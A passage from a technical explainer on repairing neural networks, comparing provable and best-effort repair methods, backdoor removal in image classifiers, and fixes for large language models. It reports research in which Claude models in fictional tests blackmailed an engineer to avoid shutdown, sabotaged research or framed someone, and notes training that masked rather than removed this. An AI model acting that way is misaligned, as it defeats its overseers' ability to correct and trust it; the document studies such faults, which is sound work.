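4. Compute the bounds again. If every box now has a proof, return the network. Otherwise, cut each unproved box in half and go back to step 2.

For step 3, Ma and colleagues divide the network into early layers, which extract features from the input, and later layers, which turn those features into a decision. For each faulty input, they look for a small box of feature values for which the later layers provably make the right decision. They then train only the early layers until the input's features fall inside that box.

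This training is ordinary gradient descent, which guarantees nothing by itself. The guarantee comes from step 4, because ProRepair returns a network only after the verifier has proved that the fix holds on every box. ProRepair stops without a repair if the training fails or the number of boxes exceeds 10,000.

Ma and colleagues ran ProRepair on 36 ACAS Xu networks that violate a known safety property, and it repaired all 36. Each repair took less than 21 seconds and ended with between 22 and 445 boxes. APRNN repaired eight of the same networks.

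ProRepair cuts a region along the input that combines a wide range with a strong influence on the unproved requirements. When Ma and colleagues cut along the widest input instead, the tool repaired 34 of the 36 networks, and its average time rose from 4.4 to 7.5 seconds.

The result of 36 against eight probably overstates the difference between the methods. APRNN needs someone to divide the input space before the repair, and Ma and colleagues used a little over 500 pieces. APRNN failed on the network N2,9 in their test, but Tao and colleagues had repaired N2,9 with 27,600 pieces, for five properties that, judging by their numbering, include this one. A finer division might have let APRNN repair some of the other networks too. ProRepair's real advantage here is that it finds a suitable division by itself and needs far fewer pieces.

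Ma and colleagues also give no accuracy figures for the repaired ACAS Xu networks, because the training and test data aren't public. Their experiment therefore doesn't show how much the advisories changed in situations that the property doesn't cover. An operator could measure this without labeled data by running the old and new networks on millions of random situations and counting how often they disagree. An expert could then review a sample of the disagreements.

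### How far the loop scales

Ma and colleagues used specifications for image classifiers that require the right label while a chosen set of pixels varies within a small range. They started with a digit reader and varied up to 16 pixels. With 16 pixels varying, ProRepair succeeded in all 20 trials and took less than a second each time. APRNN succeeded in 18, took more than 12,000 seconds on average, and in the worst case lowered accuracy by 20 points.

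Tao and colleagues saw a loss of less than half a point in their own 16-pixel experiments with APRNN. The two teams chose their images differently, so APRNN's side effects may depend heavily on the case, and an operator shouldn't rely on either figure.

Ma and colleagues then let more inputs vary, using a classifier of small color photographs and 50 trials at each size:

| Inputs that vary | Successful repairs out of 50 |
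|---|---|
| 20 | 50 |
| 40 | 50 |
| 80 | 49 |
| 120 | 48 |
| 160 | 41 |

Accuracy after repair averaged about 76% at every size, and the average time never exceeded about two seconds. On the same classifier, APRNN had handled at most nine dimensions.

In the largest test, all 784 pixels of a digit image could vary by up to 0.001, and ProRepair succeeded in 49 of 50 trials. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as it usually does in such experiments, that range is smaller than one step of gray in an ordinary 8-bit image (about 0.004), so the region around an 8-bit image would contain no other 8-bit image. The test shows that ProRepair can handle hundreds of dimensions, but it offers little evidence of protection against changes that a camera could record.

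The verifier limits how large a region ProRepair can repair. With more inputs or wider ranges, the verifier's bounds become looser, and ProRepair may keep splitting boxes without reaching a proof. Ma and colleagues estimate that verifiers that always give a definite answer can handle networks with hundreds of units, while verifiers based on looser bounds can handle around 100,000. They found that a stronger verifier let ProRepair repair regions with more dimensions, so the method should improve as verifiers do.

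### Solving for the weights and the bounds together

*Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) presents PREPARED, a method that finds and verifies new weights in one step instead of guessing and checking them in a loop. It writes the verifier's bounds on the network's outputs as formulas with the weights as unknowns, then uses a linear-program solver to find the smallest weight change that brings the bounds into the permitted range. Since the bounds contain the output for every input in the region, all of those outputs are then in the permitted range too.

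Changing the weights of several layers would again produce products of unknowns, so Tao and Thakur change the weights of only one layer. In later layers, they change only the constants, which the network adds and never multiplies. They leave earlier layers unchanged, so an operator can keep the linear program small by editing only the last few layers of a large network.

For a ReLU, the upper bound needs only two inequalities, which require it to be at least zero and at least as large as the upper bound on the unit's input. These inequalities are exact whatever the new weights are. The lower bound uses a straight line and loses some precision. Tao and Thakur also give formulas for tanh and two other smooth curves.

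The bounds can be much wider than the range of real outputs. In the original toy network, A ranges from 0.5 to 1.5 over the interval, and B from 0 to 0.5. Combining these ranges while ignoring that both depend on the same x gives output bounds of −1.5 to 0, although the real output stays between −1 and −0.5. A solver using such bounds may make a larger change than necessary or find no solution when one exists.

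Tao and Thakur tested PREPARED on networks and properties from a 2022 verification competition. They compared it with two loops that each combine an existing repair method with a verifier. One used APRNN, and the other used DL2, which adds a penalty to ordinary training whenever the network breaks a rule.

| Method | One property at a time (423 problems) | All properties together (66 problems) |
|---|---|---|
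| PREPARED | 423 | 62 |
| Loop with DL2 | 185 | 45 |
| Loop with APRNN | 117 | 48 |

Each method had ten minutes to meet a single property and an hour to meet all of a network's properties together. PREPARED solved each single-property problem within 45 seconds. The loops did relatively better on the combined problems, and PREPARED failed on four of them.

### What makes region repair hard

Tao and Thakur note that finding weights that meet a specification over a whole region is NP-hard. As with verification, no known method solves every case efficiently.

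Several of these methods nevertheless provably run in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows only moderately with the size of the problem. This doesn't contradict the hardness result, because either the time is polynomial in a quantity that can itself grow very fast, such as the number of corners, or the method sometimes misses a repair that exists.

| Method | What changes | What drives the cost | What a failure means |
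|---|---|---|---|
| Two-channel repair (Sotoudeh and Thakur) | One layer of the value channel | Corners of all linear regions inside the specified region | Proof that this layer has no repair, unless the solver ran out of time |
| REASSURE (Fu and Li) | Adds a patch per faulty linear region | Number of faulty linear regions | Possibly conflicting requirements, which the software may not report |
| APRNN (Tao and colleagues) | Several layers | Corners of the specified region | A repair may still exist |
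| ProRepair (Ma and colleagues) | Early layers | Number of boxes and quality of the bounds | A repair may still exist |
| PREPARED (Tao and Thakur) | Weights of one layer, constants of later ones | Size of the layers being edited | A repair may still exist |

After a failure, dividing the region more finely may help, as may another reference input for APRNN or a stronger verifier for ProRepair.

### Checking the specification itself

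None of these methods can detect that the specification is wrong or incomplete. When Tao and colleagues call the repaired N2,9 "provably safe", they mean that it meets five written properties. Where those properties don't apply, the network may give any advisory, including a worse one than before the repair.

APRNN's repair of the toy network shows that a fix can meet a specification and still be useless. The repaired network outputs −0.5 for every input between 0.5 and 1.5. If this output were a steering command, the vehicle would steer the same way in every situation in that range. The specification permits this because it only sets limits on the output. An operator who wants the output to fall as x rises has to add that requirement to the specification.

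A gun detector that never raises an alarm passes a weak specification in the same way. Before repairing an ACAS Xu network, the operator could check whether a network that always gives the same advisory would meet every property.

Some requirements compare the outputs for two inputs. For example, a bank may want its network to make the same decision about two loan applicants who differ only in sex. The specifications in this section can't express such requirements because they set limits on the output for one input at a time. Ma and colleagues leave the repair of unfair decisions for future work.

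### Rounding the weights

The proofs treat weights as exact numbers, but the device that runs the network has to round them. In the two-channel repair of the toy network, A's weight must be exactly 0.8. Any smaller value breaks the requirement at x = 0.5, and any larger value breaks it just below x = 1. But 0.8 has no exact binary form, and the common 32-bit format stores it as roughly 0.80000001. Strictly speaking, the stored network therefore violates its specification.

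An error that small rarely matters in practice, but many devices store weights much more coarsely to save memory and power. If a chip can store only multiples of 1/64, it can't store any weight for A that preserves this repair. The two values closest to 0.8 are 0.796875 and 0.8125. With 0.796875, the output at x = 0.5 is about −0.398, which is too high, and with 0.8125, the output just below x = 1 is close to −0.8125, which is too low.

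APRNN's repair of the same interval tolerates rounding much better than the repair with the smallest weight change. APRNN's output of −0.5 is 0.1 away from the nearest limit, and the chip can store B's new constant exactly. Even if A's weight were off by 0.06 in either direction, every output would stay in range.

A margin inside the permitted range also helps here, provided it exceeds the largest shift that rounding could cause. In the two-channel example, the linear program has no solution for any narrower range, so an operator who requires a margin immediately knows to try another layer or method.

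After rounding, the operator should run the verifier again on the weights that the device will use. But a verifier that assumes exact arithmetic still misses the small errors the chip makes when it multiplies or adds. Nobody can test every input in a region on the device, so the margin must also be large enough to cover these errors.

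## Fixing without a guarantee, and how the two kinds compare in experiments

To make a best-effort fix, an operator changes the network using a procedure that often works, then tests the result. The operator can retrain the network on more data, fine-tune it on the failures, or search for the weights behind the fault and adjust only those. Some of these methods run in seconds, and they can handle networks too large for a linear program or a verifier. In experiments, they sometimes do less damage than a guaranteed fix and sometimes far more.

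### Retraining and fine-tuning

Retraining and fine-tuning both use gradient descent, the procedure that originally trained the network. The software runs some labeled examples through the network and computes the loss, a number that grows as the answers get worse. It then computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. It moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the whole process many times. The operator chooses the size of the steps (the learning rate), the number of examples per step and when to stop.

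A fix by retraining usually takes four steps:

1. Collect the failures and work out what they have in common, such as snow in the background.
2. Gather or generate more examples of that kind, and label them.
3. Add them to the original training data and train again, either from scratch or from the current weights.
4. Compare several versions on a separate validation set and keep the best.

Methods differ mainly in how they get the new examples. You et al. describe several. DeepRepair learns the visual style of the pictures the network got wrong and applies it to others. FSGMix uses a few failures to estimate how it should alter pictures, then adds two altered copies of every training picture. HUDD groups the failures by what happens inside the network and picks new pictures that resemble typical members of each group. Apricot adds no data. It trains copies of the network on different parts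 of the training set, then moves the faulty network's weights toward those of the copies that handle the failures correctly.

Retraining needs the original training data, new labels and a lot of computing time. Fine-tuning needs only the deployed network and the failures, perhaps with some inputs that the network already gets right. But the loss covers only those examples, so nothing stops gradient descent from changing the network's answer to any other input. The operator can limit the damage by changing a single layer, penalizing large weight changes or stopping early, although any of these may leave some failures uncorrected.

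### Searching for the weights behind a fault

Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, object that retraining may not remove the failure and may break correct answers along the way. Their tool, Arachne, changes only a few weights:

1. Take the weights that feed the last layer and rank them by the size of their gradients on the failures.
2. For the top-ranked weights, also compute how much each one contributes to the output. Keep a weight unless another beats it on both measures.
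3. Create a set of candidates, each with random new values for the chosen weights.
4. Score each candidate by running the network on the failures and on a sample of inputs it originally got right.
5. Move each candidate toward the best values it has found so far and the best that any candidate has found, with some random variation. Then go back to step 4.

This kind of search is called particle swarm optimization. The score in step 4 is

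(failures corrected + 1) ÷ (loss on the failures + 1) + (correct answers kept + 1) ÷ (loss on those inputs + 1)

Suppose the operator has 10 failures and a sample of 100 correct answers. One candidate fix corrects 8 failures and keeps 90 correct answers, while another corrects 3 failures and keeps all 100. If every loss equals 1, the first scores 4.5 + 45.5 = 50 and the second scores 2 + 50.5 = 52.5. Arachne would select the second, even though it leaves 7 of the 10 failures uncorrected. The formula doesn't require a candidate to correct every failure, so the operator has to check what the winning candidate corrects.

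In one test, Arachne reduced the most common type of mistake by 27.5% in a classifier of small color photographs. Sohn and colleagues suggest using it as a patch until the operator can retrain the network properly.

*Causality-Based Neural Network Repair* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents CARE, a tool that looks for faulty units in every layer. CARE estimates each unit's causal effect by setting the unit's output to chosen values and measuring how the misbehavior changes. It then picks the 10% of units with the largest effects and uses particle swarm optimization to search for better weights for them.

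CARE's targets include backdoors, which are hidden rules that an attacker plants during training. A backdoored network works normally unless a picture contains a trigger, such as a small patch of pixels, in which case it gives the answer the attacker chose. CARE cut the success rate of such attacks from over 98% to below 1%, and it also lowered the violation rate of safety properties to below 1%. Under CARE, a property counts as repaired once its violation rate falls below a chosen threshold, so a repaired network may still violate it on some inputs.

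I-REPAIR is for operators without access to the training set. It uses gradients to find weights that affect the failures more than the correct answers, then adjusts those weights by gradient descent. *NeuRecover* (2022) compares the network with earlier versions saved during training, so it works only if someone kept them. *DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) adjusts or switches off individual units instead of changing the weights.

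How well a repair works can depend heavily on which weights it changes. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents SHARPEN, which ranks units by their contribution to the fault. On one backdoored network, adjusting the top-ranked units cut the attack's success by 99%, compared with 0.5% for randomly chosen units. However, SHARPEN found those units by comparing the attacked network with a clean version from before the attack, and an operator who had a clean version could go back to it instead.

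### Why a failed search proves nothing

The toy network shows how gradient descent can miss a fix. As before, the operator wants a higher output at x = 0.5 and may change only w, the weight of unit B. w starts at 1, and the output stays at −0.5 until w passes 2. The gradient is therefore zero, and gradient descent never changes w, whatever the learning rate. But a fix exists, since setting w to 2.4 raises the output to −0.3.

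A particle swarm might find 2.4 because it makes larger, partly random jumps, but it tries only a limited number of candidates. CARE stops after at most 100 rounds, or after ten in a row without progress, and reports that it could not repair the network. Another run with different random numbers might succeed.

For the same reason, a successful search can't show that its fix is the best available. Sotoudeh and Thakur point out that gradient descent can't rule out that different settings would give a better result, so the operator may have to try many combinations. Their own linear program can show that no smaller change to the chosen layer would work. But no method in this section or the two before it can prove that its fix breaks the fewest possible correct answers.

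### The 2021 comparison with fine-tuning

Sotoudeh and Thakur compared their two-channel method with two kinds of fine-tuning. Plain fine-tuning changed all the layers and ran until the network got every listed input right. A cautious version changed one layer, penalized large weight changes, and stopped when accuracy on a held-out quarter of the list began to fall.

On SqueezeNet, both the two-channel method and plain fine-tuning corrected every listed photograph. They differed in the accuracy lost on about 500 ordinary photographs:

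| Photographs on the list | Two-channel repair, best layer | Plain fine-tuning, two settings |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 points | 8.2 and 10.2 points |
| 200 | 1.1 points | 9.6 and 9.6 points |
| 400 | 5.1 points | 11.1 and 13.8 points |
| 752 | 5.3 points | 13.4 and 15.4 points |

For the full list, the best two-channel repair took eight and a half minutes, and fine-tuning took between 82 and 153 minutes.

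The comparison somewhat favors the two-channel method, because Sotoudeh and Thakur tried it on ten layers and reported the one with the lowest drawdown, while the table gives only two settings for fine-tuning, chosen after a small manual search. Repairs to earlier layers could reduce accuracy much more, so an operator would have to try several layers and measure each one to get the result in the table.

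Cautious fine-tuning did not reduce accuracy, but it fixed almost nothing. After fine-tuning with all 752 photographs, the model labeled between 18.2% and 19.4% of them correctly, compared with 18.6% before.

The results for foggy digits were closer. The original network read 19.5% of new foggy digits correctly. After a repair along 100 lines of increasing fog, accuracy on those digits and on clean ones changed as follows:

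| Method | Gain on new foggy digits | Loss on clean digits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-channel repair, layer 2 | 42.9 points | 2.4 points | 10 min 56 s |
| Two-channel repair, layer 3 | 46.0 points | 5.9 points | 18 s |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 60.0 points | 3.2 points | 1.6 s |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.05 | 37.7 points | 31.4 points | 3.1 s |

With the lower learning rate, fine-tuning beat the layer 3 repair on all three measures. It lost slightly more accuracy on clean digits than the layer 2 repair but gained 17 percentage points more on foggy ones. An operator who mainly wants to read new foggy digits could reasonably choose fine-tuning, even though it guarantees nothing about the points between the samples. With the higher learning rate, fine-tuning badly damaged the network. On a list of 50 lines, it never finished and left the network little better than guessing.

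On the ACAS Xu network, Sotoudeh and Thakur checked 5,466 situations that the original network had handled correctly. The network still handled all of them correctly after the two-channel repair, but it got 650 wrong after plain fine-tuning. After 78 minutes of fine-tuning, it also still got some of the points used for fine-tuning wrong.

This test gave fine-tuning few errors to correct, though. Sotoudeh and Thakur fine-tuned the network on random points from the ten slices, using as many points as the two-channel method had corner points. The original network got only three of these points wrong, while the fine-tuned network got 181 wrong. In practice, an operator would fine-tune on known violations.

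The cautious version did much better on the same data. When it changed either of the last two layers, it removed all 5,466 known violations outside the slices, while the two-channel repair removed 5,176. The cautious version introduced errors in fewer than 1% of the situations that had been correct. But it still got between 10 and 50 of its training points wrong, so it did not meet the specification on the slices.

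### When a guaranteed fix ruins the network

Ma and colleagues tested ProRepair and four other methods on backdoored image classifiers, covering all 24 combinations of two network designs, four datasets and three attacks. In each, the specification required the true label for 50 pictures containing the trigger. The two best-effort methods, I-REPAIR and an "unlearning" method called SEAM, also received clean pictures amounting to 1% of the training data.

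One combination shows how far the measures can diverge. The network, VGG11, classifies German traffic signs, and the attack blends a faint pattern into the picture:

| Method | Guaranteed | Listed pictures right | Ordinary pictures right | New pictures with the trigger right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | – | 0% | 97.6% | 1.2% |
| Two-channel repair | Yes | 100% | 8.4% | 10.6% |
| APRNN | Yes | 100% | 5.4% | 11.8% |
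| ProRepair | Yes | 100% | 96.7% | 88.8% |
| SEAM | No | 90% | 80.5% | 55.5% |
| I-REPAIR | No | 6% | 96.6% | 1.9% |

The two-channel method and APRNN met their guarantees, but the resulting networks were useless for reading signs. An operator who checked only the listed pictures would still have picked one of them. I-REPAIR barely changed the network and left the backdoor in place, so an operator who checked only ordinary accuracy might have kept the backdoor.

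ProRepair met the same specification and lost less than one point, so the guarantee didn't cause the damage. Ma and colleagues attribute the damage to the choice of layers, since the two-channel method and APRNN changed late layers while ProRepair changes early ones. For a finite list, ProRepair is close to fine-tuning, because it trains the early layers by gradient descent and then checks every listed picture.

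The damage also depended on the network. On the VGG networks, the two older guaranteed methods lost at least 39 points every time they returned a repair. On ResNet18, which has a different design, they lost between about 1 and 40 points. In one ResNet18 test, they lost 1.2 and 0.7 points while ProRepair lost 3.1, but ProRepair corrected far more new pictures that contained the trigger.

I-REPAIR's results were just as uneven. It corrected about 35% of the listed pictures on average, but none in five combinations and all in one. In that one, also on traffic signs but with a different attack, the repaired model kept 96.8% accuracy and correctly labeled 67% of new pictures with the trigger.

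Ma and colleagues also repaired digit readers on lists of 100 blurred, foggy or otherwise corrupted digits, but this time they tested no best-effort methods. For one network, they report results for 15 kinds of corruption. As in Tao and colleagues' tests, REASSURE lost no accuracy on clean digits and barely helped with new corrupted ones, raising average accuracy from 75.3% to 75.4%. ProRepair raised it to 88.1% but lost 0.7 points on clean digits.

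### Sixteen methods on five datasets

You et al. compared 16 existing methods and proposed no new one. They tested them on five image datasets, each with a different network, from a small digit classifier to DenseNet121, which has 249 layers and classifies images under 1,000 labels. They used separate images for training, making the fix, choosing the best version and final testing, and ran each method three times.

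The faults were ordinary mistakes rather than planted ones. The repair rate in this study is the share of the old network's mistakes on the test pictures that the new network corrects. No method used the test pictures to make its fix, so the repair rate measures generalization rather than efficacy.

| What the methods change | Number of methods | Average repair rate | Average negative flip rate | Average relative change in accuracy |
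|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole network, mostly by retraining or fine-tuning | 6 | 14.82% | 1.94% | +0.17% |
| Selected units or weights | 8 | 7.32% | 1.72% | −1.01% |
| Particular layers, or an added patch | 2 | 5.99% | 0.94% | −0.50% |

The repair rate is a share of the mistakes, and the negative flip rate is a share of all test pictures, so the two columns can't be compared directly. For example, Editable Training, which trains a network so that later edits do less damage, corrected 36% of the mistakes on one dataset and caused new mistakes on 12% of all pictures. The original network was wrong on about 34% of the pictures, so the corrections also came to roughly 12% of all pictures, and accuracy barely changed.

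Of the 80 combinations of method and dataset, 17 produced no usable result. In five, the method lowered accuracy by more than 10%. In two, it failed while running, once because it ran out of memory. In the other ten, it didn't suit the network or the data. REASSURE, for example, needs at least three consecutive fully connected layers, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. The averages leave out all 17 cases, which makes methods that failed often look better than they are. Editable Training ruined the network on three of the five datasets.

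In just 11 of the remaining 63 cases, a method corrected more than 5% of the mistakes without lowering accuracy. Ten of those 11 cases used methods that change the whole network.

Results also got worse as networks got larger. Apricot corrected over 70% of the small digit reader's mistakes but took almost 14 hours. It corrected 2.6% of mistakes on a 69-layer network, and it lowered DenseNet121's accuracy by more than 10%. Arachne corrected about 0.3% of DenseNet121's mistakes.

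The study provides very little evidence about guaranteed fixes. It lists the two-channel method and APRNN among 36 published methods but tests neither, and it doesn't list ProRepair. It tests REASSURE on two datasets and 3M-DNN, which uses a verifier to search for small changes, on four. The 3M-DNN tests used a reduced form that changed only one part of each network. The bottom row of the table covers only these two methods, so its low negative flip rate is based on six cases and can't be generalized to all guaranteed methods.

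You and colleagues also tried running both the old and fixed networks and averaging their confidence in each label. In the five cases they tested, this and similar combinations reduced new errors while keeping accuracy fairly high. But the operator has to run two networks, and any guarantee for the fixed network doesn't automatically hold for the average.

### Why the studies disagree

Many of these numbers come from researchers comparing their own method with others. Sotoudeh and Thakur's method did best in most of their tests, as did ProRepair in Ma and colleagues' tests and SHARPEN in its developers' tests. Even honest tests may favor the new method, because researchers know its settings best and choose problems it was designed for. A comparison by You and colleagues, who had no method to promote, found none that was best in every respect. They also note that some earlier studies used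 test pictures to make the fix or to choose the best version, which can make results look better than they are.

Whether APRNN or I-REPAIR preserves more accuracy depends on the setup. In Ma and colleagues' tests on VGG networks, APRNN greatly reduced accuracy, while I-REPAIR usually lowered it by less than six points. Sun, Chen and colleagues tested both methods on a larger VGG network with three backdoor attacks, and found that I-REPAIR lowered accuracy by 38% to 52% and APRNN by less than 3%. On ResNet18, which method lost less accuracy depended on the attack.

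The number of failures may explain part of the reversal. Ma and colleagues gave each method 50 failing pictures, while Sun, Chen and colleagues used 1,000 pictures for the fix. I-REPAIR often left the network nearly unchanged when it had few failures to work with, but with more it blocked most attacks and did much more damage. This can't be the whole explanation, because more requirements should make APRNN's task harder, yet its results improved. The two teams also used different pictures and planted the backdoors differently.

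They measured success differently, too. Ma and colleagues required the network to give a picture with the trigger its true label. Sun, Chen and colleagues counted an attack as blocked if the network gave any label other than the attacker's. If an attacker wants stop signs read as speed limit signs, a network that reads them as yield signs passes only the second test.

The type of fault also matters. A backdoor has one cause, so correcting 50 examples can correct thousands of others. The ordinary mistakes in the study by You and colleagues probably have many unrelated causes, which would help explain its low repair rates.

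A method that works well on small networks can fail on larger ones. In Sun, Chen and colleagues' tests, CARE cut the success of backdoor attacks by at least 83% on two networks for small images. On a network for larger photographs, it ran for about 11 hours and cut the attacks' success by less than 2%.

### What to measure before accepting a fix

Since rankings change from one network to the next, an operator can't choose a fix from published averages. A single good figure is not enough either. GenMuNN, one of the methods that You and colleagues tested, broke almost no correct answers, but on four of the five datasets it also corrected nothing. Whoever proposes a fix, guaranteed or not, should supply the following for the network that will actually run:

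1. The share of listed failures that the fixed network gets right, along with the exact requirement. For a region, this means the verifier's result.
2. The share of similar failures, kept out of the fix, that it now gets right. For a backdoor, these would be new pictures with the same trigger.
3. The number of ordinary inputs that went from right to wrong and from wrong to right, counted separately for each label. A traffic-sign reader that gains on speed limits and loses on stop signs may be worse than before.
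4. The effect on other properties the system needs. In You and colleagues' tests, HUDD made networks easier to fool with small, deliberate changes to the input on every dataset. On a set of face photographs, 3M-DNN made a measure of unfairness between racial groups 44% worse.
5. The results of several runs, if the method uses random numbers. On one dataset, Arachne corrected an average of 5.4% of the mistakes, with a standard deviation of 3 points across three runs.
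6. The same measurements for plain fine-tuning at several learning rates and, if the network allows it, for a guaranteed repair of several layers. Without them, the operator can't tell whether a cheaper method would have done as well.
7. A record of every layer and setting tried, including the failures, and of the data used to choose among them. The final figures should come from inputs that played no part in making or choosing the fix.

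## Fixing large language models

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, picks one and adds it to the text. This resembles a classifier choosing a label, so the linear programs that repair image classifiers partly apply here too. But an operator who wants a model to stop insulting people or inventing facts can't yet get a proof that it has stopped.

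### Why the proofs don't simply carry over

The one correct label for a photograph of a fox squirrel can be written into a specification, but a question to a chatbot has countless acceptable answers, and nobody can list them all. Nor can anyone list all the bad answers, because a word that is harmless in one sentence may be an insult in another.

A proof also needs a rule that a computer can apply, and there is no formula for "harmful" or "false". Operators usually rely on human reviewers or on a second neural network that rates text. Even if they prove something about the second network's ratings, the text can still be harmful or false where those ratings are wrong.

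Region repair also has trouble with rewordings of a question. A box of pixel values contains every slightly altered version of a picture, but rewordings don't form a box. They differ in length and word order, and two questions that differ by one word can need opposite answers.

Language models are also too big for current verifiers, which can handle around 100,000 units at most. The smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards, has about 37,000 units in its main layers, but it runs all of them for each token. A text of 100 tokens therefore involves about 3.7 million units.

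### Training the model further

The most common fix is more training. The operator collects examples of good answers and uses gradient descent to make them more likely. Alternatively, the model writes its own answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. To save memory, operators often use LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

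Such training can fix a model's behavior in the test that revealed a fault but leave the fault in place elsewhere. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models had blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant in a similar dilemma that did not take the unethical option. The average rate of misbehavior on three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also gave ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

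Training on cases like these tests did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. An operator who looked only at the tests would have thought the problem nearly solved. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of fix risky because it makes a fault harder to detect without removing much of it.

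In another set of examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Training on these examples achieved the same improvement on the tests with one twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model did best in the audits. Its low test score is also better evidence, because the training examples didn't resemble the tests.

In the final step of preparing the examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the company's written principles. Without that step, the misbehavior rate was 19% instead of about 1%. An operator who sees little change from this kind of fix may therefore have poor examples rather than the wrong method.

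### Editing a stored fact

Model editing, which was designed to correct wrong or outdated facts, changes some of a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a particular question. ROME, a widely used editor, treats certain layers as lookup tables. The numbers that enter such a layer when the model processes a name act as a key, and the numbers that leave it act as the stored value. ROME works out which value would lead to the new answer, then changes the weights so that the key produces that value.

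AlphaEdit, a later editor, is meant to protect other facts. It collects keys from ordinary text and allows only weight changes that barely change the layer's outputs for those keys. Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, and the editor wants to raise the output for the key (1, 1) by 2 while protecting the key (1, 0). The smallest change adds 1 to each weight, but this also raises the output for the protected key by 1. Adding 2 to only the second weight still raises the output for (1, 1) by 2 and leaves the output for (1, 0) unchanged, but it raises the output for an unprotected key, (0, 1), by 2 instead of 1. How well AlphaEdit protects other facts therefore depends on how well the sample of ordinary text covers their keys.

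Editors usually succeed on the fact itself, but the consequences of that fact often don't change with it. If an edited model states that Kostaive is a vaccine against COVID-19, and that COVID-19 can cause respiratory failure, it should also connect Kostaive with preventing a disease that can cause respiratory failure. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing*, tested several editors on questions that need such steps. These are some of their results for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights:

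| Method | Accuracy on edited facts | Accuracy on questions that build on them |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 36% | 25% |
| ROME | 98% | 24% |
| AlphaEdit | 92% | 24% |
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 32% |
| IBKE | 92% | 48% |
| IBKE with extra training | 96% | 89% |

After a ROME edit, the model did no better on the follow-up questions than before. IBKE, the researchers' own editor, did much better because they had first trained it on many edits and the related answers each one should change. The extra training in the last row included a few examples from the same set of questions, so an operator editing a different kind of fact may get a result below 89%.

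*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more basic problem. The researchers edited 1,000 facts in a Llama model with 8 billion weights, then asked about the same facts in different ways. One test, common in this field, gives the model hints by supplying the correct beginning of the answer before it predicts each next token. A multiple-choice test includes both the old and new answers as options.

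| Editor | New answer, with hints | New answer, without hints | Chose new answer in multiple choice | Same, after a contrary edit and a repeat of the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 18.1% | 33.7% | – |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2% | 78.0% | 79.4% | 56.8% |
| RLEdit | 93.6% | 72.5% | 41.9% | 27.8% |
| UltraEdit | 89.9% | 58.5% | 37.3% | 34.2% |

Gu and colleagues use the term "surface compliance" for cases where an edited model writes the new answer but doesn't choose it over the old one. They conclude that the edit never replaced the old memory. A simpler explanation is that the edit works only for one form of question. Either way, a user who asks in another form may get the old answer.

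AlphaEdit's changes went deeper, but the model's scores on general tests fell as the number of edits grew. The changes were also easy to override. When the prompt included a passage supporting the old answer, the model chose the new one only 5.9% of the time. A chatbot that looks things up in company documents could therefore repeat a corrected error if one outdated document remains.

Gu and colleagues replaced the new answers with false ones, then applied the original edits again. None of the three models returned to its earlier score (last column of the table). A second edit may therefore not cancel the first, so an operator who plans to undo an edit later should keep a copy of the original weights.

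Long series of edits used to ruin a model. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that some newer editors keep working through 20,000 edits because they rescale each edit using running averages from all earlier edits. Early edits also made later ones more successful. But stable editors do not always make thorough edits. Two of them, RLEdit and UltraEdit, barely changed the multiple-choice answers in Gu and colleagues' tests.

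Other editors keep the changes outside the main weights, which makes them easier to remove. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REPAIR*, store edits in separate copies of a layer, and a monitor deletes the copy with the highest error rate and retrains it on the failures. They want to prevent, among other failures, answers leaking from one edit into another. In their example, a model asked for the release date of a show's fifth season answered "2006", which was the answer to an edited question about an athletics competition.

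Many faults involve more than a single wrong fact. Models that help programmers sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register a malicious package under the invented name. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents BOUND, a method that finds the parts of a model that most affect how likely it is to recommend invented names. It then trains small LoRA additions in those parts to make real names more likely and invented ones less likely.

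BOUND cut the rate of invented package names by 79.9% on the prompts used for the fix and by 65.4% on new prompts of the same kind. The reduction was 34% when the models suggested installation commands and only 12.8% when they wrote code. The last figure would matter most to an operator of a coding assistant. Several rival methods reduced invented names partly by making the model recommend fewer packages of any kind.

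### WARP: a listed guarantee for text classifiers

*WARP* applies constraint-based repair to models that classify text. The operator supplies a repair list of misclassified texts to correct and a second list of correctly classified texts to protect. A solver expresses these requirements as inequalities and looks for the smallest change to the second-to-last layer that satisfies them. The inequalities are only approximate because that layer's output passes through further units, so WARP applies the change, recalculates the inequalities and repeats until the real network classifies every text on the repair list correctly.

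The researchers tested the repair method on two small models and two tasks, judging whether a review is positive and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The repair lists contained 47 to 108 texts. In all four combinations of model and task, the repaired model classified every listed text correctly, including the protected ones. But it misclassified 7% to 16% of the other texts that it had classified correctly just before the repair. When the researchers left out the protected texts, accuracy on other texts dropped to nearly zero.

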